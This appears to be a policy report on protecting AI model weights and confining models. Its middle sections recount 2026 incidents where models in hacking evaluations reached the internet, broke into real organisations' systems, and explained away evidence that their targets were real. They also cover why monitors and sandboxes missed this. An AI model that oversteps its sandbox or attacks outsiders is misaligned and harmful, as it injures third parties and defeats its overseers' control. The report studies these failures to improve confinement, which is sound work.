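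A developer can reduce the risk by releasing keys only to machines it has listed in advance, in rooms it can inspect. Hardware makers can revoke the certificate for a signing key once they know the key has been stolen, but by then the weights may have been stolen too. Some protection therefore has to come from guards, cameras and the kind of shielded building described in the SL5 draft. If the host employs the guards, the developer still has to trust the host.

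Pattern Labs and Anthropic classify physical attacks as a "systemic" risk, meaning one that comes with the components no matter how carefully a developer sets them up. They generally advise handling systemic risks by watching for newly published flaws and installing patches promptly. This helps little when the manufacturer doesn't intend to issue a patch.

The exclusion of physical attack also affects which security level a host can claim, because RAND asks for physical protection in a TEE at both SL4 and SL5. A host that relies on the affected processors probably can't meet that condition with the chips alone, even if it has set up everything else correctly.

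### What the SL5 draft asks of AI chips

Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to protect a model even when an attacker controls the rest of the machine or physically attacks the chip. They cite Nvidia's Blackwell generation as an example of hardware that does not yet do this. Blackwell relies on a TEE on the main processor to isolate its memory and verify its code, so an attacker who compromises the processor also removes part of the AI chip's protection.

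Under the draft, the chip would control its own memory. It would cut off the host's access before decrypting any data, and restore that access only after encrypting the results. Its identity key would be installed during manufacture and stay in storage the host can't reach. It would accept firmware only if the manufacturer had signed it, because firmware runs all the other protections and an attacker who replaced it could turn them off. Chips working together on one model would also verify each other directly, without relying on the host.

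Tamper protection would have to cover the chip's computing cores and memory, because the weights are in readable form wherever the chip uses them. Protecting only the small component that stores the keys is easier but would leave the weights exposed. A chip that detects interference might erase its sensitive data.

Current chips also lack a defence against what the draft calls composition attacks. Even if a chip checks that each operation is approved, a hostile host could arrange approved operations in an order that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in two remedies. The chip's firmware could check the whole sequence of operations, an approach demonstrated by Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, engineers could combine many operations into larger blocks and verify that these can't leak data, alone or together. Developers could do this without the chip maker's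 help, but it would make the software more complicated. The draft leaves open whether either remedy is practical for training a model or studying its internal workings, where the operations change often.

A developer can't add most of these features to chips it already owns. Chip makers take years to develop them, so the draft urges AI companies to press for them while the next designs are still at an early stage. According to the draft, it is unclear whether suitable chips will be available by its target of 2028 or 2029.

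Even if a chip met every requirement, the developer would still have to trust its manufacturer. Someone who altered the design or the production process could add a backdoor that bypasses all the other protections. The draft calls for anti-tamper measures during manufacture, X-ray inspection and electrical testing. It also mentions the Trusted Foundry programme, through which the US government vets chip suppliers, but private companies can use it only for work on government contracts.

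### Secure weight modules

Some security engineers would rather replace the general-purpose machine than keep adding protection to it. *AI Security Priorities* proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store a model's weights and perform all computation on them internally. The paper's experts ranked the module eighth in importance among their priorities, four places below confidential computing.

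The idea resembles the hardware security modules that banks use for cryptographic keys. A bank's computer sends the module a payment to sign, and the module returns the signature without revealing the key. A secure weight module would similarly accept a question and return an answer without revealing the weights. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions that someone could use to copy the weights.

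The main benefit of using a single device with a few fixed functions would be a much smaller system to defend. Even an advanced trusted execution environment depends on dozens of hardware and software components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The device's critical parts might even be simple enough to verify formally, which is probably impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors.

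Inside the module, one area of memory would hold the weights, which could be written there only once. A separate area would hold questions, intermediate results and answers. Fixed connections between the two would let the chip calculate with the weights but not copy them into the second area. An independent monitor would check the chip's operations and raise an alarm if any were invalid.

The module would also make it harder to remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. It can run the model but not train it further, so even a customer who owned the module couldn't use it to remove the safeguards.

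No secure weight module is ready for use. A bank's security module contains a fairly simple chip, while a secure weight module would need something close to a full AI chip in a sealed case. AI chips give off much more heat than conventional computing hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that an enclosure has to remove this heat without weakening its security boundary. The paper says suitable enclosures still need research, as does memory that erases itself when somebody tampers with it.

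Existing standards for tamper resistance were not written explicitly for state attackers. *AI Security Priorities* cites estimates from leading firms that resistance to such attackers would take 18 months to four years to develop. If work began when the paper appeared, it would finish between January 2028 and July 2030, so the four-year estimate would miss the SL5 Task Force's target. According to the paper, a complete module is "several years away" from production, which is too far off for a developer to plan its next release around one.

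The module would also need maintenance. A firmware update changes the fingerprint in the attestation, so manufacturers need a way to issue updates without locking out legitimate users or leaving the module temporarily vulnerable. Engineers would have to diagnose faults without looking inside, perhaps from signed error reports that contain no information about the weights. The paper suggests a target of slowing the model by less than 10%.

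Someone would also have to control the keys. In current TEE systems the hardware vendor does this by default, but a government or foreign customer might want another arrangement. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that these modules could support international agreements on how countries use AI, since each side could verify where certain models run. Such an agreement would be hard to reach if one country's chip maker held all the keys.

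Distillation would also remain possible, because the module still has to answer questions. The module could return less detail, add a little random noise or check for suspicious patterns of questions, but each of these can make the model less useful or flag honest customers. The paper calls this an open problem that must be solved before the modules can achieve their full purpose.

### What the authorised model does

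These tools control who can read or copy the weights, but they don't restrict what an authorised model does through its outputs. A model in a TEE can still use the internet and run code if the host allows it, even though the TEE keeps the weights secret.

An attestation shows that a particular program is running on particular hardware. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, that program is a general-purpose loader that can run many different models, so a well-behaved model and a dangerous one could produce the same attestation. A developer could add a fingerprint of the weights to show which model is running, but that still wouldn't show how the model will behave.

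Confidential computing can make a model harder to supervise. In one version of the design, the customer's questions stay encrypted until they are inside the TEE, so neither the host nor the developer can read them. This is useful for a hospital with patient records, but it also removes the oversight that lets a developer spot and ban dangerous users. If something goes wrong, investigators may be unable to look inside the TEE, a difficulty that *AI Security Priorities* lists among the barriers to wider use.

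The developer could restore some oversight by putting its own filters in the trusted execution environment beside the model. Attestation would let it confirm that the customer hadn't removed them, which is useful on a machine the customer owns. The developer would still have to choose filters that work and limit the tools and networks the model can reach. Encrypting the weights in memory would not, for example, have kept OpenAI's models out of Hugging Face's systems.

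## Confining a running model in a contractor's test environment

Confinement is hardest in tests of hacking ability, because the evaluator wants the model to attack something. Evaluators often set a capture-the-flag exercise, in which they build an imitation company network, hide secret text on one of its machines, and tell the model to break in and retrieve it.

Evaluators switch off some of the model's safeguards for these tests. Public versions of a model run behind classifiers, and a poor score with those in place might only mean that the classifiers blocked the attempt. The developer would then learn little about what the model could do for a thief who had copied its weights.

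The missing safeguards normally do much to confine a model. OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the infrastructure around one hacking test and found that the public ChatGPT product's software and standing instructions could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Without such safeguards, confinement depends mostly on the test environment. The model's safety training may still restrain it, but an evaluator can't rely on that when nobody has measured the model's abilities yet.

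### What a test environment has to do

A language model can only write a command as text. Other software runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated computer set up for the test, and returns the result to the model. A single test can involve hundreds of these exchanges, and an evaluator may run thousands of tests before a release, so most of the time no person is watching.

The environment's most basic function is to block outside connections. The sandbox usually needs a link to the model and often nothing else. The evaluator also has to block internet access from any supporting service the sandbox can reach, such as an internal software repository, because the model could otherwise reach the internet through it.

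The environment must also limit credentials. A model can use any password or key left inside the sandbox, and if hundreds of tests share a key, a fault in one test can spread to the others.

A person or program must watch the model's actions as they happen. Ordinary security software does this poorly because most of what a model does in a hacking test is an attack. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, runs such tests for several large developers. According to its paper *Addressing Recent Incidents*, existing tools flag most of the activity that the test permits. A useful monitor therefore has to distinguish targets that are in scope from those that are not.

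A monitor is of little use unless it, or a person it alerts, can stop the run. The contractor can stop it by shutting down the sandbox, and a developer that keeps the model on its own machines can stop it by rejecting requests from the sandbox. Their agreement should let either company act without waiting for the other.

The environment also has to keep logs of the model's reasoning, commands and network traffic where the model can't alter them. These logs let investigators find a failure that everyone missed at the time, although they don't confine the model.

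### Anthropic's tests at Irregular

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests and stopped them all that day. It found failures of its own in old logs and reported the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

The company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model got into the real systems of an outside organisation from within Irregular's environment or while interacting with it. The six runs made up three incidents, each with a different victim.

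| Organisation | Model and runs | Effect | Whether the model stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner of a website with the same name as the fictional target | Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | The model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | No, though its written reasoning eventually recognised the system as real in all four runs |
| A security company | Claude Mythos 5, one run | Harmful code that the model had put online ran on 15 outside systems, one of them the company's, and the model then got further into the company's infrastructure | No, it reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
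| A company with no connection to the test | An internal research model, one run | The model broke into an application on the internet | Yes, after concluding that the target was real |

The machines had a live internet connection, although the instructions in every run told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about the faulty setting until the July review.

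In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), a person familiar with the matter gave a slightly different explanation, saying that the sandbox had internet access to make the tests realistic but that the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. It is therefore unclear whether someone chose to connect the sandbox to the internet or just left the connection open. Either way, trying to load an ordinary website from the test machine before the first run would probably have revealed the connection.

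The earliest incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic had identified all three by 24 July, and it notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, at least 88 days after the first incident. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July hadn't detected anything, and it was still trying to contact the third. Nearly all the delay came before discovery, so a 72-hour reporting deadline would hardly have shortened it.

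Better supervision could have shortened the delay. The internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it found one it could enter. Even a crude network alarm should have caught that scanning in a test without internet access. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample about 47%.

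From April, Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It had also set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, but this rule evidently didn't extend to the contractor. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic conceded that these efforts had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

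In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, but its August post said they were both. Anthropic thought the models may have explained away evidence that the targets were real, and had been willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, tendencies that correcting a network setting does not address.

### Three more developers in the same environment

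Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that its models had reached the internet through a faulty setting at Irregular and broken into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported three days later that a Meta model had also compromised an outside organisation during Irregular's tests.

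Google's case became public only in September, after a Wall Street Journal report. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Gemini had got into three companies' systems in May, and Irregular had told the affected developers in late July. Google said it had made sure the three companies knew, and that the model stopped in all three cases.

ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce the matter because it believed its safety checks had worked as intended. That assessment of the checks seems too favorable, since the model stopped only after it had entered someone else's system. ETV Bharat also mentions a fourth Anthropic incident, which Anthropic disclosed later.

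Irregular traces the developers' disclosures to a single test scenario, in which a model helps a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers chose a company name they believed nobody was using, but their background check missed a little-known web address. The instructions gave the model the correct internal addresses, and in most runs it kept to them. Irregular says fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations went wrong, usually after hundreds of steps.

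This account doesn't fit easily with Anthropic's, which describes a different fictional scenario for each of its three incidents, so one badly chosen name can't explain them all. Open internet connections could explain all three.

Irregular compares finding these runs in its logs to looking for a needle in a "highly suspicious haystack". Software would indeed struggle to tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one by the model's behaviour. But in a sealed test, the software only needs to flag connections to outside addresses, because any such connection is a fault. Irregular's argument is stronger for tests that deliberately include some internet access.

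Time pressure may also have contributed. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of evaluations, which can involve thousands of simulations across several models. It now says it needs a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with customers, and that it should recheck fictional names before every run because people register new web addresses all the time.

Outside experts disagreed about how much the field has to learn from this. Matthew Mittelsteadt of IAPS told Semafor that making sure models can't reach the internet is a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, thought existing best practices might no longer be enough. Mittelsteadt's criticism fits the Irregular cases better, because the models used a connection that was already open.

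The cases also show a risk of relying on a shared contractor. A fault at one company exposed four competing developers, none of which could see the others' logs. Sharing a contractor also helped to spread the warning, because Irregular could alert its other customers once Anthropic had found the problem.

### OpenAI's own test environment

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during tests that OpenAI ran itself, so no misunderstanding with a contractor was involved. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as highly isolated. The models had no direct internet access and could install software only through a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. However, the store could reach the internet, and until early July many tests shared one credential for it. The models got out through flaws in the store's software.

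OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in, according to the technical report it published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the store as a message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
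| 5 July | After the store failed, staff found signs that an intruder had administrator-level control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the store and removed the shared credential from new tests, then resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | OpenAI did not detect it |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI investigated, began stopping the tests, and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

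The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI had working alarms and could have stopped the test, so the June failure was largely an error of judgement. Staff who expect a hacking test to produce suspicious activity may treat an alert as part of the exercise. The people who responded in July also lacked information that colleagues had known since May.

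The design of the test made matters worse. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages during the incident. OpenAI thinks agents stuck on apparently impossible tasks tried increasingly risky ways to get an answer.

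Similarly, at Irregular, two of Anthropic's three incidents began after a model had trouble reaching its intended target. Checking that a task can be solved is probably a confinement measure as well as a form of quality control.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also ran its own environment, but it deliberately left internet access open so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July.

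Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The institute ended every run and isolated the relevant machines within about an hour. It had no monitoring specific to the test, so the alarm came from its general defences three days after the activity began. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alert.

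AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and concedes that it didn't revisit that judgement soon enough. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack but didn't cover how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to complete within its intended scope.

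### How much depends on who runs the environment

| | Irregular, for Anthropic | OpenAI | AISI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Contractor | Developer | Government body |
| Internet access | Open, though Anthropic thought it was closed | Closed, except through a flawed internal service | Open by choice |
| How the operator or developer found out | Review of old transcripts | Security alert | Security alert |
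| Time to detection | About three months from the earliest incidents | 11 days after agents regained internet access in July | Three days |

When a contractor runs the test environment, two companies have to agree on every setting, and the failure in Anthropic's tests occurred between the two. However, OpenAI had a comparable gap between its own teams. Moving tests in-house removes the need to coordinate with a contractor, but it doesn't guarantee that the right people hear about a problem.

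A separate environment can also protect the developer. Anthropic's tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems, while OpenAI's agents eventually gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud. A developer could get the same protection from a separate site of its own, so this supports separation more than it supports using contractors.

None of the operators had a live monitor that recognised the breach and stopped the run before a model affected outsiders. The evidence supports this conclusion better than it supports any ranking of contractors, developers and government bodies. AISI detected a problem fastest, but one agent's unusual traffic happened to trigger its alarm, and a less conspicuous agent might have continued for longer.

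These cases are too few to show which kind of operator is safest, and they differ in the models, the tasks and the intended internet access. The four developers at Irregular all used that contractor's environment, so their cases don't count as four independent contractor failures. These cases are also known only because somebody noticed them or went back to look, and other testing firms may have had similar failures without finding them.

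Agents acted out of bounds in about 8% of AISI's runs and in one in 23,500 of the runs that Anthropic reviewed, but these apparent failure rates aren't comparable. Anthropic's total includes far more than the faulty tests at Irregular, and some of AISI's agents used accounts and material that an earlier agent had left behind. A fair comparison would need the number of similar tests each kind of operator ran, including those in which nothing went wrong.

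### New testing rules and outside reviews

Anthropic paused external hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. On 31 August it said they had resumed under practices that it had asked every organisation testing such models with reduced hacking safeguards to adopt:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default and connects only to the model's interface, with the access keys kept outside. The evaluator verifies this before every evaluation.
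- The evaluator has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, offline and under close supervision, and confirms that each task is solvable in principle.
- The prompt lists the permitted targets and actions, and tells the model not to use the internet instead of claiming that it has no access.
- A monitor that knows the test's limits follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model exceeds those limits, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

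Replacing the claim that there is no internet with an instruction to stay off it is a small but sensible change to the prompt. The instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures the network, whereas the claim would become false and could mislead the model about what is real.

The practices allow exceptions for tests that need internet access, if Anthropic and the evaluator judge that they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its limits. They don't include an outside audit, though Anthropic promised in July to check its vendors more rigorously. Anthropic has also built a classifier for its own tests that blocks escape attempts before the command runs. An automatic block is valuable because people can dismiss alerts. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments, much as OpenAI's staff let a test continue in June.

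OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring with hindsight about that incident, so the claim is weak evidence that the system would catch a different one. OpenAI also promised to review how it agrees internet access, credentials, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers.

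AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test. According to Semafor, Irregular has cut off internet access entirely until it has a new process for confining models. Real attackers use the internet, so testing a model without it may understate what the model could do for them. As a compromise, OpenAI provides cached internet content for some tests through a tightly controlled service.

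Outside review has been limited so far. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The result was METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Redwood Research also published. It covers 26 June to 13 July and focuses on the agents' behaviour. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew in May, and why that information didn't reach the people who needed it, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

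METR wants independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says this would include letting them run the models involved and analyse training data. Anthropic and AISI said in August that they planned to have METR review their incidents, but neither gave a publication date.

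METR's access has since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic said it had given six METR employees access to its systems comparable to that of its own risk-assessment staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings on incidents without approval, subject to limited redactions.

Redactions can still limit what outside researchers publish. In November, METR published an analysis of how fast Anthropic is developing its models, separate from this new arrangement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR complained that Anthropic's redactions had limited the detail it could give. An Anthropic co-founder accepted that the redactions made the work harder for others to check.

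## What a private custodian may lawfully do to hold, stop or recover a model

A private custodian can usually stop a model on its own machines within minutes, without anyone's permission. Once a copy is on somebody else's machine, the custodian has little more legal power than any other victim of theft, and has to work through the machine's owner, a court or the police.

### On the custodian's own machines

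Most of a custodian's everyday powers come from owning or leasing the building and the equipment. The custodian can refuse entry to visitors or order them to leave, and anyone who stays after that is trespassing. It can pull out a network cable, shut down a server, suspend an employee's account or wipe its own disks. Guards who search bags at the exit usually rely on consent, so the custodian should make searches a condition of entry.

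These powers are enough to stop most confinement failures if someone uses them in time. AISI ended all its runs within about an hour of its alert and did not need anyone's permission. OpenAI's staff could lawfully have stopped their hacking test in June, but decided not to.

A host has similar physical control, but over a model that belongs to someone else. Its contract with the developer mainly determines what it may do against the developer's wishes. Standard cloud terms commonly let a host suspend a customer who hasn't paid, has broken the acceptable use rules or is endangering other systems. If a developer's model started attacking outsiders from the host's machines, the host would probably have sufficient grounds to suspend the developer.

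Courts are reluctant to make a host take back a customer it has suspended. In January 2021 Amazon suspended the social network Parler over violent posts, and Parler asked a federal court in Seattle to order Amazon to restore its service. The judge refused, noting that Parler hadn't denied breaking Amazon's terms.

Amazon had promised to preserve Parler's data, however. Deleting a customer's files is much harder to justify than suspending its service, because deletion can't be undone. Hosts usually reserve the right to delete only after the contract has ended and a grace period has passed. A host that wiped a developer's only copy of a model in an emergency would have to explain why disconnecting the machine wasn't enough. A host that suspends or deletes without good grounds owes contract damages, subject to any agreed cap.

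The host has fewer rights if the developer owns the servers and rents only floor space and electricity. The host generally may not log in to the servers or open them, though the lease may let it cut the power.

### Retrieving a copy from someone else's computer

If a custodian traces a stolen copy of a model to a server and discovers the password, logging in to delete the copy would probably be a crime, even though the thief had no right to have the model.

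The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 USC § 1030. It forbids anyone to intentionally access a "protected computer" without authorisation and obtain information from it. In practice, that term covers almost any device connected to the internet, including many abroad. The Act separately forbids sending a program or command to intentionally cause damage without authorisation. Damage includes making data unavailable, so a remote command to erase the weights would qualify.

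The Act exempts authorised investigations by law-enforcement and intelligence agencies but has no such exemption for victims. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have given victims a defence for some intrusions into an attacker's computer, but neither became law.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 similarly makes it an offence to knowingly gain unauthorised access to a program or data, with a maximum sentence of two years. Deliberately or recklessly impairing a computer or hindering access to its data carries up to ten years. The Act protects police powers but gives victims no general right to enter another person's machine to recover or disable stolen files.

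Thieves often store files on machines they have hacked, so a company that attacks those machines in response may damage computers belonging to a hospital or a school. The attack could also alert the thief, who would then move the copy.

The restriction also applies when the custodian's own model caused the problem. When code from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems during the tests at Irregular, Anthropic would have needed the owners' permission to enter and clean those systems. It is therefore important to notify the owners quickly, even when the developer knows exactly what went wrong.

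A developer can rely less on others by using a program that erases the weights when its permission to run lapses, as the confidential-computing design allows. The customer agreed to run such a program, so the developer doesn't have to break into the customer's machine. But this won't stop a thief who has the decrypted weights, since he can load them into another program.

A custodian has slightly more legal latitude to recover physical objects. At common law, an owner who promptly chases a thief may use reasonable force to take back stolen property. A guard could therefore probably recover a drive from an intruder in the car park, but could not follow the intruder home the next day and search the intruder's computer.

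### Seizure orders and Microsoft's botnet cases

A custodian that can't lawfully access a machine can ask a court to intervene. In an emergency, a US federal court can issue a temporary restraining order before hearing the other side. The order normally lasts up to 14 days and can forbid someone to use or copy the weights, but it works only if that person obeys.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret ask a court, without warning the person who holds it, to have federal officers seize the material. Model weights should qualify as a trade secret if the developer has taken reasonable steps to keep them secret.

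The judge may grant the order only in extraordinary circumstances. The owner must show that the holder would evade an ordinary order and would hide or destroy the material if warned, and that immediate and irreparable injury would otherwise follow. The owner must also show that it is likely to prove misappropriation. It must describe what the officers should look for and, as far as it reasonably can, where. An owner that has publicised its request can't get the order.

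A federal officer carries out the seizure. The developer may not take part, but the court can let an independent technical expert help. The expert would be important in a search for weights, because a thief could split the file or give it an innocent name. The court must hold a hearing within seven days unless those affected agree to another date. The developer must also provide security in case the seizure proves wrongful.

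The court has custody of the seized material until the hearing. It must protect the material from physical and electronic access, and may not let anyone connect a seized drive to a network without both sides' consent. A courthouse is unlikely to meet RAND's higher security levels. The developer can ask the judge to encrypt the drive, and should probably do so at once if the drive holds frontier weights.

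Seizure orders were rare in the Act's first year. Five Minute Law's *Ex Parte Seizure Orders Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017) attributes this mainly to the power of ordinary restraining orders, which most judges who considered the question found adequate. In 2016, however, a federal court in New York ordered a seizure from a former employee who had ignored its earlier orders.

The DTSA's seizure procedure is also poorly suited to rented servers. The person named in the order must have taken the secret improperly, or conspired to, and must have actual possession of the property to be seized. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's 2016 report on the bill, officers couldn't use such an order to seize an innocent operator's server merely because a customer had stored a stolen secret there. The procedure would have been much better suited to the files that Linwei Ding downloaded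 to his own computer.

Microsoft has used other laws to get at criminals' servers in a series of civil cases against botnets, which are networks of hacked computers that criminals control remotely. In 2010 a federal court in Virginia ordered the company that runs the .com registry to disable 277 internet addresses used by the Waledac botnet. In the Rustock case a year later, US marshals helped Microsoft seize servers from five hosting companies, and Dutch police helped with the part of the network outside the United States. The US seizure relied on trademark law because the botnet's spam misused company names, and a stolen model might not involve such misuse.

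Microsoft has since used a similar approach to protect AI models. In December 2024 it sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get around the safeguards on OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft. The court allowed it to seize a website central to the scheme. The group had stolen access rather than weights, so losing its tools and credentials damaged the operation.

Cutting off internet addresses does much less to stop someone who has a stolen model's file than to stop a botnet. A botnet's operators send orders to thousands of machines through those addresses and lose control when the addresses stop working. Someone with the model file needs only a computer with enough chips and can use the model without a public address.

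The method can also harm bystanders. In 2014 a court let Microsoft take over internet addresses from a company called No-IP to block malicious software. Microsoft made a technical error, and No-IP said millions of its innocent users lost service. The companies settled within days. The judge had not heard from No-IP before issuing the order, and might have written a narrower one if he or she had.

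### What private guards may do

A guard at a private data centre generally has the same power of arrest as any other member of the public, plus whatever authority the owner has given him over the premises. The citizen's power of arrest depends on each state's law, according to a federal definition reproduced by the legal database Lexaris. In California, for example, anyone may arrest a person who commits an offence in front of them. If a guard arrests someone over an earlier felony that turns out never to have happened, the arrest is unlawful and the suspect can sue.

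Guards also have to limit the force they use. Most US states don't allow deadly force merely to protect property, although Texas permits it in some circumstances. Guards might therefore be allowed to shoot a thief who threatens them with a knife, but not one who simply walks out with a model worth billions.

Congress has extended guards' powers at nuclear sites. Under section 161A of the Atomic Energy Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can authorise guards at the facilities it licenses to carry machine guns and other weapons that state law, and parts of federal law, would otherwise forbid. The guards may work for a contractor, but they must have suitable training, pass a fingerprint check and need the weapons for their duties.

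This matters most in states with strict gun laws. Larson reported in *Power* magazine that the NRC had authorized six nuclear power plants in New York and California to override those laws. Under federal regulations (eCFR), once the NRC approves an operator's application, only guards who have passed the firearms check may take duties that require the weapons.

Congress passed section 161A in 2005, but it couldn't take effect until the NRC issued guidelines in 2009. The full rules came in the NRC's *Enhanced Weapons, Firearms Background Checks, and Security Event Notifications* (2023), which also requires operators to report suspicious activity, hostile acts and lost or stolen weapons. An equivalent law for AI data centres could take just as long to put into practice.

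Section 161k, not section 161A, gives a power of arrest to armed guards who protect federal property at nuclear facilities. They may arrest someone without a warrant for a federal offence committed in front of them, or for a federal felony they reasonably believe the person has committed. A contractor's employee may do this only while the suspect is at the scene or fleeing directly from it.

The Department of Energy's rules narrow the power further by listing the offences for which its guards may make arrests, including theft of government property, sabotage and trespass on the department's sites. For other offences, according to FindLaw's copy of the rules, a guard must rely on a citizen's power of arrest, get deputised or leave the arrest to the police. The department later added assault on a federal officer to the list, but only for guards who are federal employees (Federal Register, 2015).

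The list omits computer hacking and theft of trade secrets, which leaves a gap for commercial AI. At Los Alamos, guards could arrest an intruder in the machine room for trespass, or someone who walked off with a government disk for theft. But an authorised user who copied OpenAI's weights over the network might not have committed any listed offence, though the guards could still call the FBI.

Congress has given arrest powers to other contractors' guards too. One section of the U.S. Code covers guards who protect NASA's property, and Justia's *Guards for Strategic Petroleum Reserve facilities* (2017) reproduces a similar law for the government's emergency oil stores. None of these laws covers a company guarding its own data centre. Congress could pass one that does, but arrest powers and heavier weapons would help mainly against physical intruders, and the thefts described in earlier sections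 were carried out by copying.

### What an agency can't leave to a contractor

If the US government takes custody of a model, it might hire a company to do most of the work, but federal law limits how much it can hand over. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an "inherently governmental function" as one so closely related to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. A 2011 policy letter from the White House budget office lists criminal investigations, prosecutions, command of troops and the direction of intelligence operations among its examples.

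A contractor can therefore run and guard the building, switch off a model when the agency's instructions call for it, and help investigators understand the logs. But a government official has to decide whether to open a criminal investigation or have an intelligence agency pursue a copy held abroad.

The Constitution separately limits the government's ability to let private companies govern others. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, it upheld a law under which coal companies proposed prices and a government agency decided whether to accept them.

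In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that an agency may rely heavily on private help if it keeps the final decision. A private non-profit company prepares the figures that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses to set a charge on telephone companies. Opponents argued that the FCC rubber-stamped those figures. The Court upheld the arrangement because the figures have no effect until the FCC approves them, "regardless of how freely given" its approval is.

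If Congress let a group of leading AI companies write binding security rules for the whole industry, the law would look much like the one in *Carter Coal*. An agency could instead adopt a private text such as the SL5 draft as its own rule, if a statute authorized it to. The agency could also let a contractor recommend which models to shut down.

The Court's test concerns legal control, which can be quite different from practical control. If only the contractor's engineers understand how a model behaves, an official may approve whatever they recommend, particularly during an emergency. The arrangement could be constitutional even if the contractor makes most of the decisions in practice.

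### When contractors share the government's protection

People generally can't sue the US government unless it has agreed to be sued. Contractors working for the government sometimes claim similar protection. Their main authority is *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction*, a 1940 case about a company that built dikes in the Missouri River for the government and washed away almost 100 acres of a family's land. The Supreme Court held that the company wasn't liable, because the government had validly authorised the work and the company had done what it was told.

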